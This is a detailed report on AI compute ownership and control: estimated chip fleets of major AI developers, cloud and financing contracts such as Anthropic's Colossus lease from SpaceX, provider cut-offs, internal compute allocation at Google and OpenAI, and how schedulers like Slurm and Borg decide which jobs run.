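| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX |

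The ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been first. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a slightly higher median for SpaceXAI, 635,000.

#### From 1.9 gigawatts to 1.7 million chips

The estimate for OpenAI starts from the company's statement that it had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks this most likely means the peak power draw of the computing equipment alone. It gives a 10% chance that the figure also includes cooling and other uses, which would mean fewer chips. After adjusting for this, for rounding and for possible errors in the company's figure, its median estimate is 1.95 gigawatts.

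The next step is to convert power into a number of chips. An H100, with its share of the server and other equipment, draws about 1,450 watts, so a megawatt supports roughly 690 of them. Nvidia's newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but has the rated speed of 2.53 H100s, so a megawatt of GB200s provides about 1,210 H100e. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, after a delay for installation. The resulting fleet includes some older chips and averages about 890 H100e per megawatt. Multiplying that by 1,950 megawatts gives 1.74 million H100e.

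OpenAI's reported cloud spending provides an independent check on the estimate from power. Dividing the spending rate at the end of 2025 by typical rental prices gives 1.64 million H100e, which is close to that estimate.

Anthropic's figure is less certain because it depends mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for it.

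#### How much of Google's compute DeepMind gets

Google owned about 4.98 million H100e at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that only 69% of them were installed and running, or 3.42 million. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. DeepMind's models use part of that half, because businesses buy access to Gemini through Google Cloud. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half:

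0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

That share of 3.42 million is about 1.58 million H100e. The true share could be from 32% to 67%, and Epoch AI admits to "significant guesswork" in both inputs. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone took about 40% of Google's capacity. This estimate is hard to reconcile with the finance chief's statement, because serving DeepMind's models to consumers would take additional capacity and leave almost nothing for Google's other internal uses.

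How Meta divides its chips is similarly uncertain. It uses many of them to choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram, and Epoch AI estimates that its AI laboratory uses about half of the chips that are running.

Together, the five developers used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running worldwide if chips take one quarter to install, which would put the five developers' share at about 38%. If installation takes two quarters, about 12 million were running and their share would be about half. The remaining chips are probably used to recommend content, serve open models and run many smaller projects, so even a perfect account of the five developers would miss a large part of how people and companies use compute.

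### The same chips listed twice

The table below lists the estimated 6.1 million H100e that the five developers used, first by user and then by owner.

| Company | Uses (million H100e) | Owns, out of the same chips (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | almost none |
| Google | 1.58 | 1.6–2.2 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | almost none |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.9 |
| SpaceX | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave together | not counted | 1.7 |
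| Amazon | not counted | 0.55–1.2 |
| Other clouds that rent to Meta and SpaceX | not counted | 0.15 |

The owner column is this report's own calculation from Epoch AI's medians. The table gives ranges for Google and Amazon because nobody outside the companies knows exactly what each one supplies to Anthropic. Epoch AI's inputs imply that Amazon's Trainium chips provided about 0.55 million of Anthropic's 1.19 million H100e. The other 0.65 million or so consists of TPUs and Nvidia chips, which could be in either company's data centers. The split among OpenAI's three main suppliers is also unclear, so the table combines them.

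OpenAI ranks first by use and Anthropic third, but both are tied for last by ownership. Amazon and Microsoft own a large share of these chips but don't appear among the users, partly because Epoch AI doesn't know how much compute their own AI laboratories have. Only Google ranks near the top on both measures, and only Meta and SpaceX own roughly as much computing power as they use.

The contrast is greater when all the companies' chips are counted. Google's 5 million H100e were nearly three times what OpenAI used, and Meta's 2.3 million also exceeded OpenAI's total. But DeepMind probably had about as much compute as OpenAI, and Meta's laboratory had less, because Google and Meta chose to use most of their chips for other things.

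### When a partner runs the developer's model

One unresolved problem with the user column is whether to count chips as the developer's when a cloud company uses them to serve the developer's models to customers. A company that wants OpenAI's models can buy access from Microsoft, which runs them on its own chips in its Azure cloud. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models in the same way.

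Epoch AI follows the companies' accounting, which differs between Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic pays for the compute, records all of the revenue and gives the cloud company a share, so its total includes the chips that supply that compute. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only 20% of the revenue from models that Microsoft hosted and did not pay for the compute, so its total excludes the chips Microsoft used to run them.

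This choice affects the comparison between the two developers. The chips that Microsoft used to serve OpenAI's models may have equalled up to 25% of OpenAI's own fleet, or about 0.44 million H100e. For Anthropic, Epoch AI started from the $360 million that the company reportedly paid its cloud partners as their share of 2025 revenue. If the partners kept 20% to 40%, sales through them came to roughly $1 billion, which suggests that serving those customers took about 10% of Anthropic's compute. Under Epoch AI's rule, which counts partner-run chips for Anthropic but not for OpenAI, Anthropic had 68% as much compute as OpenAI. Including these chips for both developers would lower that to about 55%, and excluding them for both would lower it to about 62%.

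The revenue a developer receives from models hosted by a partner is a poor guide to whether it controls the partner's chips. Epoch AI points out that a developer may lack operational control over those chips, meaning that it can't take them away from customers and give them to its researchers. Microsoft, not OpenAI, decides how many chips to set aside for OpenAI's models, and customers' requests determine what those chips compute. In April 2026 the two companies renegotiated, and OpenAI stopped receiving revenue from models that Microsoft hosts. This removed the financial reason for counting those chips as OpenAI's, although the same chips could go on running the same models.

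A count based on operational control would leave out chips that partners run for OpenAI and perhaps for Anthropic. But an outsider would need to see the contracts to know which chips a developer can reassign.

### Counting by country

Governments face the same question when they want "sovereign" compute. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) divide compute sovereignty into three levels: how much AI compute is in a country, the nationality of the companies that own the data centers, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. A country that does well on one level can still do badly on another.

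One study counted the cloud regions, which are clusters of large, interconnected data centers, of nine public cloud providers that together have about 70% of the global market. Three are American (Amazon, Google and Microsoft), three Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) and three European (Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud). The data came from the providers' public websites and the screens that customers use to order machines. OECD's *The geography of AI compute* describes the method.

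According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, 132 of the 225 cloud regions had AI chips. They were in 33 countries, nine of which had only chips suited to inference. The United States had 26 of the regions, China 22 and the European Union 27.

Counting by the provider's nationality gives a different result. American companies run 87 of these AI hubs worldwide, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. Only 26 hubs are in the United States, so American companies run at least 61 in other countries. South Africa has four AI data centers, as many as South Korea or Australia, but foreign companies own all of them, according to iAfrica. The third level is the chip supplier. Most of the chips in the study came from Nvidia, so a European provider with a data center in its own country usually still depends on an American supplier.

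When considering ownership, Hawkins and colleagues assign the highest level of sovereignty to countries where domestic companies run data centers. Only the United States, China and a few European countries qualify. The researchers don't claim that one level is best for every purpose. A government worried about a cut in supply may care most about where the data centers are, while one worried about foreign pressure on companies may care more about who owns those companies.

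Counting regions ignores their size, so a region with a few thousand chips counts as much as one with a few hundred thousand. China appears almost level with the United States in this study, but Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own only about 5% of the world's compute. The method also misses smaller local providers and companies that don't sell public cloud services, such as Meta.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* partly corrects for size by weighting 775 data center projects outside the United States by investment. By that measure, American companies operate 48% of the total. The paper treats this as a source of power for the US government, which can regulate American operators even after the chips are abroad, when it is too late for export controls. For this purpose, the operator's nationality matters more than the landlord's. At Abilene, for instance, a government could use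 the law to control the chips through Oracle, Crusoe or OpenAI, depending on what it wanted to stop.

None of the three levels covers the country's ability to direct what its data centers do. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) defines sovereignty as the ability to observe a system, make and validate decisions about it, and act on those decisions within local limits. A government could have domestic data centers, owners and even chips, and still not know which jobs were running.

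### How far a refusal could reach

Counts of chip owners show how concentrated computing power is. Five companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, so a developer that falls out with one of them has few other sources of very large capacity. Showing how much a particular developer could lose also requires matching owners with users. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Indiana campus, built for Anthropic, held 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025. That was about 40% of the compute Anthropic used.

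The comparison gives only an upper limit on this power. A contract may forbid the owner from using it, and the ability to close the campus would not have let Amazon choose what Anthropic ran there.

Data on chip users come closer than ownership data to showing who decides how computing power is used, because they identify the company using the chips, but they don't show who within that company decides. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between serving customers and research and development, which means about 870,000 H100e went to research and development. That number, like a count of owned chips, would be the same whether people or AI agents had chosen the experiments.

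## What contracts and company reports show about who grants and withdraws capacity

OpenAI and Anthropic run their models mainly on other companies' chips, so their contracts determine how long they keep that capacity and what could make them lose it. Most of these contracts are confidential, but some of the terms came out in 2026, when SpaceX and then Anthropic had to describe their largest agreements to investors before selling shares to the public. Inside a company, executives usually give chips to one team and take them from another without a contract, and outsiders learn about it from earnings calls, interviews and people unhappy with the result.

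### What a tenant buys

The cheapest capacity comes with almost no guarantee of access. Amazon rents out spare machines at a discount as "spot instances" and can take them back with two minutes' warning. A developer can't serve millions of customers on those terms, so it reserves capacity. The provider agrees to supply a certain amount for several years, and the developer agrees to pay whether or not it uses the machines. Lawyers call this take-or-pay.

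Anthropic has promised to pay Google at least about $121 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $45 billion for computing capacity, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. It must pay even for capacity it leaves idle, but only as the providers deliver it. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's own customers can leave whenever they like. Anthropic therefore carries most of the risk that demand will fall.

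Take-or-pay also leaves the choice of jobs to the tenant. If a developer has reserved 100,000 chips for a year, another experiment adds nothing to its bill, though it uses chips that could have done other work. The provider collects the same rent whether the chips train a model, run a chatbot or sit idle, so it has little financial reason to care how they are used. But the developer has a strong reason to keep them busy, and giving researchers or AI agents a standing budget is an easy way to do that. In the first half of 2026, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic about $9 billion, or 55% of its revenue of $16.3 billion, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). A year earlier they had cost about twice its revenue at the time.

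Some of the capacity in these contracts may never exist. In *Anthropic, Amended*, a newsletter article on the company's filings, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) classifies $213.8 billion of Anthropic's arrangements as conditional because they depend on another company's financing, buildings or approvals, or because one side can terminate them. Anthropic expects to spend only $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027. Until then, a bank that refuses a builder's loan may affect Anthropic's future capacity more than anyone at Anthropic does.

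Smaller customers have less choice. Some cloud providers now ask start-ups to sign for several years, pay up to 30% in advance or find a guarantor, according to *硅谷AI现状*, 量子位's Chinese summary of Western press reports. An owner that sets such conditions decides who gets large amounts of compute.

The owner also keeps some rights after a customer starts using its computers. Amazon's standard agreement for cloud customers includes an acceptable use policy that forbids, among other things, illegal activity and attacks on other computers. Amazon can suspend a customer immediately upon notice if the customer's activity threatens the security of Amazon's service or exposes Amazon to legal liability. It can also end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice. Large customers negotiate their own contracts, and a developer that promises Amazon $110 billion presumably gets better protection.

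Sometimes a company that supplies computing power also seeks the right to buy its customer. In April 2026 SpaceX agreed to supply chips to Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, and to work with it on improving AI models. A linked agreement gave SpaceX the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares. If SpaceX gave up the option, or Cursor ended it because of a serious breach by SpaceX, SpaceX would owe Cursor $10 billion in fees. SpaceX has since signed a merger agreement. A customer may thus become a division of its supplier, whose executives can then allocate its chips directly.

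### Borrowing against buildings and chips

AI companies often finance data centers through a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold certain assets and the debts that paid for them. Outside investors put in some of the money, lenders supply the rest, and the AI company rents the assets. The lenders' main security is the assets and the rent.

Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana belongs to a joint venture. Funds that Blue Owl manages own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%, according to Bloomberg's *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (2025). The venture is spending about $27 billion on buildings and on long-lasting power, cooling and network equipment. Meta manages the construction and the property, and will be the tenant.

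Meta signed leases with an initial term of four years, which it can extend. *Study*, a blog post by the investor findvalue23, describes five four-year periods starting in June 2029 and says Meta must pay full rent from then even if construction is late, though it would get credits back over time. Because Meta can leave after any period, it also gave the venture a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operations. If Meta leaves and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta pays the difference up to a cap. For example, if the guaranteed value were $20 billion and the actual value $14 billion, Meta would owe $6 billion unless the cap was lower.

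Accountants have their own test of who controls a vehicle like this. Under American rules, a company must generally put the vehicle's debts on its own balance sheet if it has both power over the activities that matter most to the vehicle's finances and a significant share of its gains or losses. Meta concluded that it did not have to include Hyperion's debt. Its auditor, EY, accepted this but listed it as a critical audit matter, a label for especially difficult judgments, according to IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026), an opinion column in a finance magazine. Meta has therefore concluded that, for accounting purposes, it doesn't control the venture that owns the campus, although it will choose every job the computers there run. Both can be true because the accounting test covers only the venture's finances.

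Investors own the buildings at Hyperion, whereas they own the chips in a financing for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. In October 2025 xAI was seeking about $20 billion for a vehicle that would buy Nvidia chips for its Colossus 2 data center and lease them to xAI for five years. investingLive (2025) described a plan for $7.5 billion from investors and up to $12.5 billion from lenders. In one transaction, a vehicle of the investment firm Valor Equity Partners financed $5.4 billion of hardware, with $3.5 billion from a group led by Apollo's funds, according to de la Maza's *Apollo funds back $3.5B GPU lease to power xAI compute and scale*. The transaction used a triple-net lease, under which the tenant pays for taxes, insurance and upkeep as well as rent, so the owner of the chips has little to do except collect the rent.

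SpaceX's prospectus nonetheless lists "full ownership of training infrastructure" among Grok's advantages. If the lease is still in place, an outside vehicle owns some of the hardware that the company describes as its own.

If xAI stopped paying rent, a vehicle like Valor's could normally end the lease, take back the chips and sell or rent them to somebody else. If the vehicle then failed to repay its loan, its lenders could seize the chips or take over the vehicle. BCLP's *Keep the “Infra” in AI Infra* (2026), a law firm's analysis, argues that lenders need clear rights over the collateral, the most important contracts and the account that receives the revenue. Lenders often also want direct agreements with the borrower's customers and suppliers, which let them take the borrower's place and keep the business going. A lender that does this mainly wants the rent, so it will probably not interfere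 with the computing jobs of a tenant that keeps paying.

Seizing the chips would be awkward. They sit in xAI's own buildings, so Longport doubts that the vehicle could easily find another customer, and moving them would be expensive. Valor also invests in xAI and might not want to push it into a crisis. These obstacles may be why investors put in nearly 40% of the money, when 10% to 20% is typical of recent data center deals. IBTimes UK's *Musk's Net Worth Nears $500B Again* describes this share as a cushion for the lenders. On the planned figures, lenders who seized the chips at the start could recover all their money by selling them for 62.5% of what they cost, compared with 85% if investors had put in only 15%.

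Lenders who foreclosed at Hyperion might get the buildings without the chips, while those who foreclosed at Colossus 2 might get only the chips. In either case, they could stop the tenant's work much more easily than run anything of their own.

### How SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to a rival

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced on May 6, 2026 that it would take all the capacity at Colossus 1, a Memphis data center with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. The owner, SpaceX, is a direct competitor. SpaceX had moved its own training to Colossus 2, and Anthropic wanted Colossus 1 mainly to serve Claude's subscribers, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

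By June the agreements covered about 325,000 GPUs across both Colossus sites. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or about $5.30 per GPU-hour, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while SpaceX handed over the capacity. The three-year total was nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Anthropic kept the rights to its models and data.

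But either company could leave before the three years were up by giving 90 days' notice. The earliest date for giving notice changed as they revised the deal. The summary of terms in the first version SpaceX published, which Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, mentions no minimum period. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings and is the source for the later dates.

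| Terms as disclosed in 2026 | Monthly fee at full capacity | First possible notice | Earliest possible end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, June | $1.25 billion | August 2026 | early November 2026 |
| Anthropic, October: first agreement | $3.1 billion for both | January 2027 | early April 2027 |
| Anthropic, October: second agreement | (included above) | March 2027 | end of May 2027 |

Musk described the June version as a 180-day lease. Six months at the full rate would have cost Anthropic $7.5 billion, a sixth of the headline figure. In a post quoted in Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*, he wrote that the short period was SpaceX's idea because "we might need the compute back at some point". According to the prospectus, the arrangement still lets SpaceX reallocate the capacity to its own projects.

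The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked SpaceX why it had not filed the contracts themselves. A company normally has to file an ordinary business contract if its business depends substantially on that contract. SpaceX answered that it did not depend on Anthropic, because chips were scarce and it could easily give the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. It also said either side could leave without penalty. This is unusually direct evidence that an owner believes it can withdraw capacity. But SpaceX had a reason to play down its dependence, because it might otherwise have had to publish the contracts.

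By October that argument looked weaker. Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion. Its fee would reach $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. One customer, which Bloomberg reported was Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, about $5 billion. Taking the chips back would now cost SpaceX about a third of its revenue unless it quickly found another tenant or used them profitably itself.

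Ending the contract would hurt Anthropic too, because much of the capacity that could replace Colossus won't arrive until later. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, mentions a first gigawatt of AMD chips that Anthropic expects in the first half of 2027 and about 400 megawatts from the data center company TeraWulf late that year. If SpaceX gave notice in January, Anthropic could lose part of its capacity in April with little to replace it. If SpaceX waited until 2028, the loss might be only an inconvenience. The clause therefore gives SpaceX less power over Anthropic as the replacement capacity arrives.

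As of December 2026, neither side can give notice yet. Once SpaceX can, Musk will largely decide whether it does, and so whether one of the largest AI developers keeps a large part of its compute. He is SpaceX's chief executive and chairman, and the prospectus put his expected share of the votes after the offering at about 82%. He controls the company outright by Means's test, which is the ability to choose most of the board.

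SpaceX made a similar deal with Google, which already owns more AI compute than any other company. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 GPUs, according to an earlier instalment of Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (2026). Google's price per GPU is more than twice Anthropic's under its June terms, perhaps because the chips are newer. Until December 31, only Google could cancel, and only if SpaceX missed a September 30 delivery deadline and a month's grace period. In that case, Google could also choose to take fewer chips for less money. After December 31, either side can leave on 90 days' notice.

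### When a provider limits or cuts off a customer

SpaceX has not used its right to end the Anthropic deal. Microsoft cut off two customers in 2025, for very different reasons.

In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing huge numbers of recorded Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft hired an outside law firm to investigate. In September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, while other work for Israel continued. By then, according to the Guardian, the unit had already moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data center in Europe. The cut-off may therefore not have ended the surveillance.

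Microsoft's other case began in July 2025, when the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft holds a large stake. A few days later, Microsoft suspended the company's email and other office services. Nayara went to court in Delhi, arguing that it had paid for its licences, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them. A cloud provider could suspend rented AI chips for the same reason. Although European officials owned none of the machines, they had affected what an Indian company could do with an American provider's computers.

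A provider can also ration a service without ending it. In 2026 Google capped Meta's use of its Gemini models. Meta owns far more chips than most of Google's customers, but it can't run Gemini on them without Google's permission, because Google doesn't release the models. A count of Meta's chips would not reveal this limit.

Public cases like these are probably a biased sample. They became known because journalists investigated, a customer sued or the companies were famous. The public usually doesn't learn of it when a provider quietly declines to renew a small customer's contract, or when a customer drops a project after reading the acceptable use policy. The second case is the kind of influence that Bachrach and Baratz described.

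### What a provider can see

Smith told employees that Microsoft's investigators had relied on the company's own business records, including accounts, internal documents and emails, and had not looked at the Israeli ministry's data. Microsoft had promised its customers that privacy. An earlier company review, before the Guardian's story, had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. A provider may be able to switch off a service within minutes but take months, and depend on press reports, to discover a reason to do so.

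Lennart Heim and colleagues set out what cloud companies could learn about AI workloads in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). A provider already knows who pays, which chips the customer has, how many there are and for how long. From this it can estimate the greatest amount of computing that a job could have used. For example, 10,000 H100s running for 60 days at 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second could perform at most:

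10,000 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × (60 × 86,400) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁶ operations

A job that used 40% of the chips' rated speed would perform about 4 × 10²⁵ operations. The provider can estimate this without reading the customer's code or data.

A cloud provider may be able to tell training from inference by looking at network traffic and power use. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange data in a regular rhythm for weeks, while inference tends to be busier during the customers' afternoon than at night. These patterns are much less useful for working out what a model is learning or why somebody wants it. If a customer splits work between several clouds, even the total amount of computing it uses is harder to estimate.

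Heim and colleagues want governments to use this position. They suggest that providers could keep AI systems secure, record large workloads, verify what customers report and enforce rules. Providers might object that customers choose a cloud partly because it doesn't look at their work, and that a provider that looked more closely than its competitors could lose business. The proposal is more plausible for checking a workload's size, which providers must measure anyway to bill customers, than for checking its purpose.

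Neither kind of information shows who made the decision. A provider that sees a training run start on 10,000 chips can't tell whether a chief executive, a researcher or an AI agent decided to start it.

### Who divides the chips at Google

Google can change who uses its chips without moving them. Epoch AI had to guess how the company divides its computing between cloud customers, Google DeepMind and everything else. In 2026, reporters found that Google executives were fighting over how to divide it.

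One of seven people with knowledge of Gemini's development who spoke to Reuters described tension between Google's cloud division and DeepMind over the limited supply of TPUs (Cai, 2026, *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*). In August Google replaced Demis Hassabis as head of DeepMind with his deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu, and Hassabis became the laboratory's chair. Leaders of the cloud division expected the change to ease the dispute over chips.

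Google co-founder Sergey Brin no longer has an executive title. According to another of Cai's accounts, he has still used his standing as a founder to push resources towards particular areas of research, including recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI technology without human help. An organisation chart would not show him as someone who allocates chips. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, he appears to have real but not formal authority, at least from day to day.

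Ownership may be part of the explanation, however. Brin sits on the board of Google's parent, Alphabet, and he and co-founder Larry Page together hold roughly half the shareholder votes. Employees therefore have good reason to take his suggestions seriously. Most of Alphabet's other shareholders also own a part of every TPU but have no such influence.

Even very prominent researchers can have their compute cut. In 2024, Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, a pioneer of modern language models, to work on Gemini and other projects. *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reports that less than two years later he wrote to one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project. Shortly afterwards he left for OpenAI. The timing suggests that the cut mattered to him but doesn't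 prove that it made him leave. According to 量子位's retelling of press reports, Hassabis had also long complained that his projects had too little compute.

Some parts of this story are better supported than others. Shazeer's note records a particular decision that affected him. The claim about Brin's influence on resources comes from one anonymous source, and Google declined to answer Reuters' questions about his recent involvement. People who talk to reporters during a reorganisation may have lost something in it, or may want to make a new boss look good. The sources agree that chips were scarce and that senior people fought over them, which is easier to believe than any one person's account of who won.

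News reports also over-represent fights. Reporters are more likely to cover a famous researcher who loses chips and joins a competitor than a hundred teams that get roughly what they asked for. These reports are useful for identifying people who can override an allocation, even when they have no formal title, but they give almost no idea how often those people do so.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

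In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to keep AI systems much smarter than people under control. It publicly promised that the team would get 20% of the compute OpenAI had "secured to date" over the next four years.

The last three words made the promise much smaller than it sounded. If OpenAI's capacity tripled every year, a fifth of its July 2023 capacity would be about 7% of the total after one year and 2% after two. It was also unclear whether the team would get this amount every year or only once, spread over the four years.

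Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never come close to delivering the 20% and had repeatedly turned down requests for chips. Jan Leike, who co-led the team and had just resigned, wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team that month. Leike had first-hand knowledge but gave no numbers, and the people who weighed his team's requests against others might give a different account. Without figures for what the team asked for and received, outsiders can't calculate how far short OpenAI fell, but both Leike and Fortune's sources described a shortage.

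If a cloud company fails to deliver chips that Anthropic has reserved, Anthropic has a contract and lawyers, and may have the right to stop paying. The Superalignment team had only a blog post promising it computing power, so it could appeal to the executives who controlled the chips, complain in public or leave.

### What Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have said themselves

On Microsoft's earnings call in January 2026, the finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company supplies computing capacity first to its own products, such as the Copilot assistants, then to its research and development teams, and gives the Azure cloud what remains. Azure had grown by 39%, and she said its growth would have been above 40% if it had received all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters.

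Hood's account is first-hand and on the record, and executives can get into legal trouble for misleading investors. She also had a reason to give it, since investors were disappointed with Azure's growth and a chip shortage is a more reassuring explanation than weak demand. Still, she confirmed that Microsoft puts its own products ahead of tenants when capacity is short. This decision concerns chips that Microsoft has not yet promised to anyone, over which an owner has the most freedom.

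Meta has revealed less. In January 2026 Mark Zuckerberg created Meta Compute, a group that plans and builds the company's future capacity, but this concerns how much Meta will have, not which team gets it. Zuckerberg apparently also decides on outside requests. According to the same 量子位 summary, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Meta for compute before Anthropic went to SpaceX, and Zuckerberg turned him down. Meta has sole control of its machines, which few tenants have, but the public knows very little about how it uses that control.

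In a 2025 podcast interview, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described how the company divided its computing power. He said that Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Fidji Simo, who ran the company's products, decided how much went to research and how much to products. The chief scientist and the head of research then divided the research share. Brockman called the process "pain and suffering" because so many of the proposals were good.

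Below them, a small team moved chips from one project to another. Brockman named Kevin Park as the person researchers went to when they needed more GPUs. Park would look for projects that were winding down and could spare some. Counts of chip owners don't include him, but he may have had more influence over what a particular chip did on a given day than anyone at the company that owned it.

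## What scheduling systems and job logs show

Kevin Park could move GPUs from one project to another at OpenAI, but software called a scheduler usually determines which job runs on them next. The people who run a cluster, the group of machines that a scheduler manages, write the scheduler's rules, and the scheduler records nearly every job. Companies rarely publish these records, but they sometimes describe how their schedulers work, and anyone can read the manuals of open-source schedulers.

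### One job from submission to completion

In the imaginary experiment at Abilene, an AI agent needed 512 chips for ten hours. Suppose the cluster uses Slurm, an open-source scheduler common on supercomputers and research clusters. The agent submits a short script that gives the number of GPUs, a time limit and the account to charge.

Slurm then checks whether that account may run the job. *Slurm job scheduler*, a guide to a physics cluster at the Technical University of Denmark, lists settings that make Slurm enforce accounts, limits and service classes. One setting, "safe", holds a job back if the account might run out of hours before the job finishes. If the team had 4,000 GPU-hours left, Slurm would automatically hold the agent's job, which needs 5,120.

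Google has long made a similar check in Borg, its in-house system for running jobs across its data centers. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) reports that Borg immediately rejected a job if the user had too little quota at the priority requested. People set the quotas outside Borg, typically for months at a time, as part of planning how many machines Google needed. Quota at high priority cost more. Every user had unlimited quota at the lowest priority, but a job at that priority might never run if the cluster was busy.

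A job that passes these checks joins a queue. According to SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin*, part of the Slurm manual, Slurm first considers jobs that are allowed to interrupt others, then jobs with a reservation, then jobs for higher-ranked groups of machines. Only after that does it compare the jobs' priority numbers. Each number is mainly a weighted sum:

priority = (age weight × age) + (fair-share weight × fair share) + (size weight × size) + …

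Each factor is between 0 and 1. Age depends on how long the job has waited, and fair share depends on how much computing time the team has used recently. Administrators choose the weights and can add a term of their own. Users can lower the priority of their own jobs, but only privileged users can raise it.

The scheduler must also find machines. Borg first lists those that could run the job and then scores them. Training jobs are harder to place because all their parts usually have to run at once. Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software on many machines, normally places each part separately, as CNCF's *Gang scheduling and topology-aware placement for AI training in Kubernetes* (2026) explains. If the agent's job needs 64 machines with eight GPUs each and only 40 are free, Kubernetes may start 40 parts, leaving their 320 GPUs idle until the other parts can start. Gang scheduling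 prevents this by starting either every part or none.

The GPUs in a training job exchange results after every step, so the job runs slowly if they are far apart on the network. A training run can lose hours of work to a single bad placement, according to *Placing Jobs on 10,000 GPUs Without Stalling the Fleet*, the cloud company Fluidstack's account of its own scheduler. If poor placement cut the agent's ten-hour job to two-thirds of its full speed, the job would take 15 hours. Two teams with equal quotas can therefore get quite different amounts of work done.

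A scheduler can also preempt a job, which means interrupting it to make room for another. The person who submitted the new job may never learn whose work it interrupted. Borg preempts the lowest-priority jobs first and puts them back in the queue. *No Idle GPUs* (Kafonek and Dorsey, 2026) describes how Runway, a company that trains video-generation models, uses preemption to share GPUs between teams. Each team has reserved capacity, which other teams can borrow when it is idle, and the scheduler takes it back when the first team needs it. This raised the company's GPU utilization by more than 20 percentage points. Together AI offers a similar arrangement to outside customers, described in *Introducing preemptible compute*, in which they pay half price and get five minutes' notice before their jobs are interrupted.

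When the agent's job ends, Slurm frees the machines and adds the hours to the team's recent use, which lowers the priority of that team's next jobs. HPC Wiki's *Fair-Share Scheduling in Heterogeneous Clusters (Admin Guide)* notes that Slurm saves accounting data for every job and calculates priorities from it. The job log therefore helps determine which jobs the cluster runs next.

### How a change in shares reorders the queue

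Fair-share scheduling aims to give each team an assigned fraction of the cluster over time. Slurm's *Depth-Oblivious Fair-share Factor* gives the older formula, which for a top-level team is:

F = 2^(−U/S)

U is the team's share of recent use and S is its assigned share. A team that has used exactly its assigned share gets a factor of 0.5, and a team that has used nothing gets 1.

Suppose teams A and B each have a share of 0.5, but A accounts for 75% of recent use. A's factor is 2^(−1.5), or about 0.35, and B's is 2^(−0.5), or about 0.71. The table shows what happens if a manager changes only the shares.

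| Assigned shares (A, B) | Recent use (A, B) | Factor for A | Factor for B | Team favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.71 | B |
| 0.75, 0.25 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | neither |
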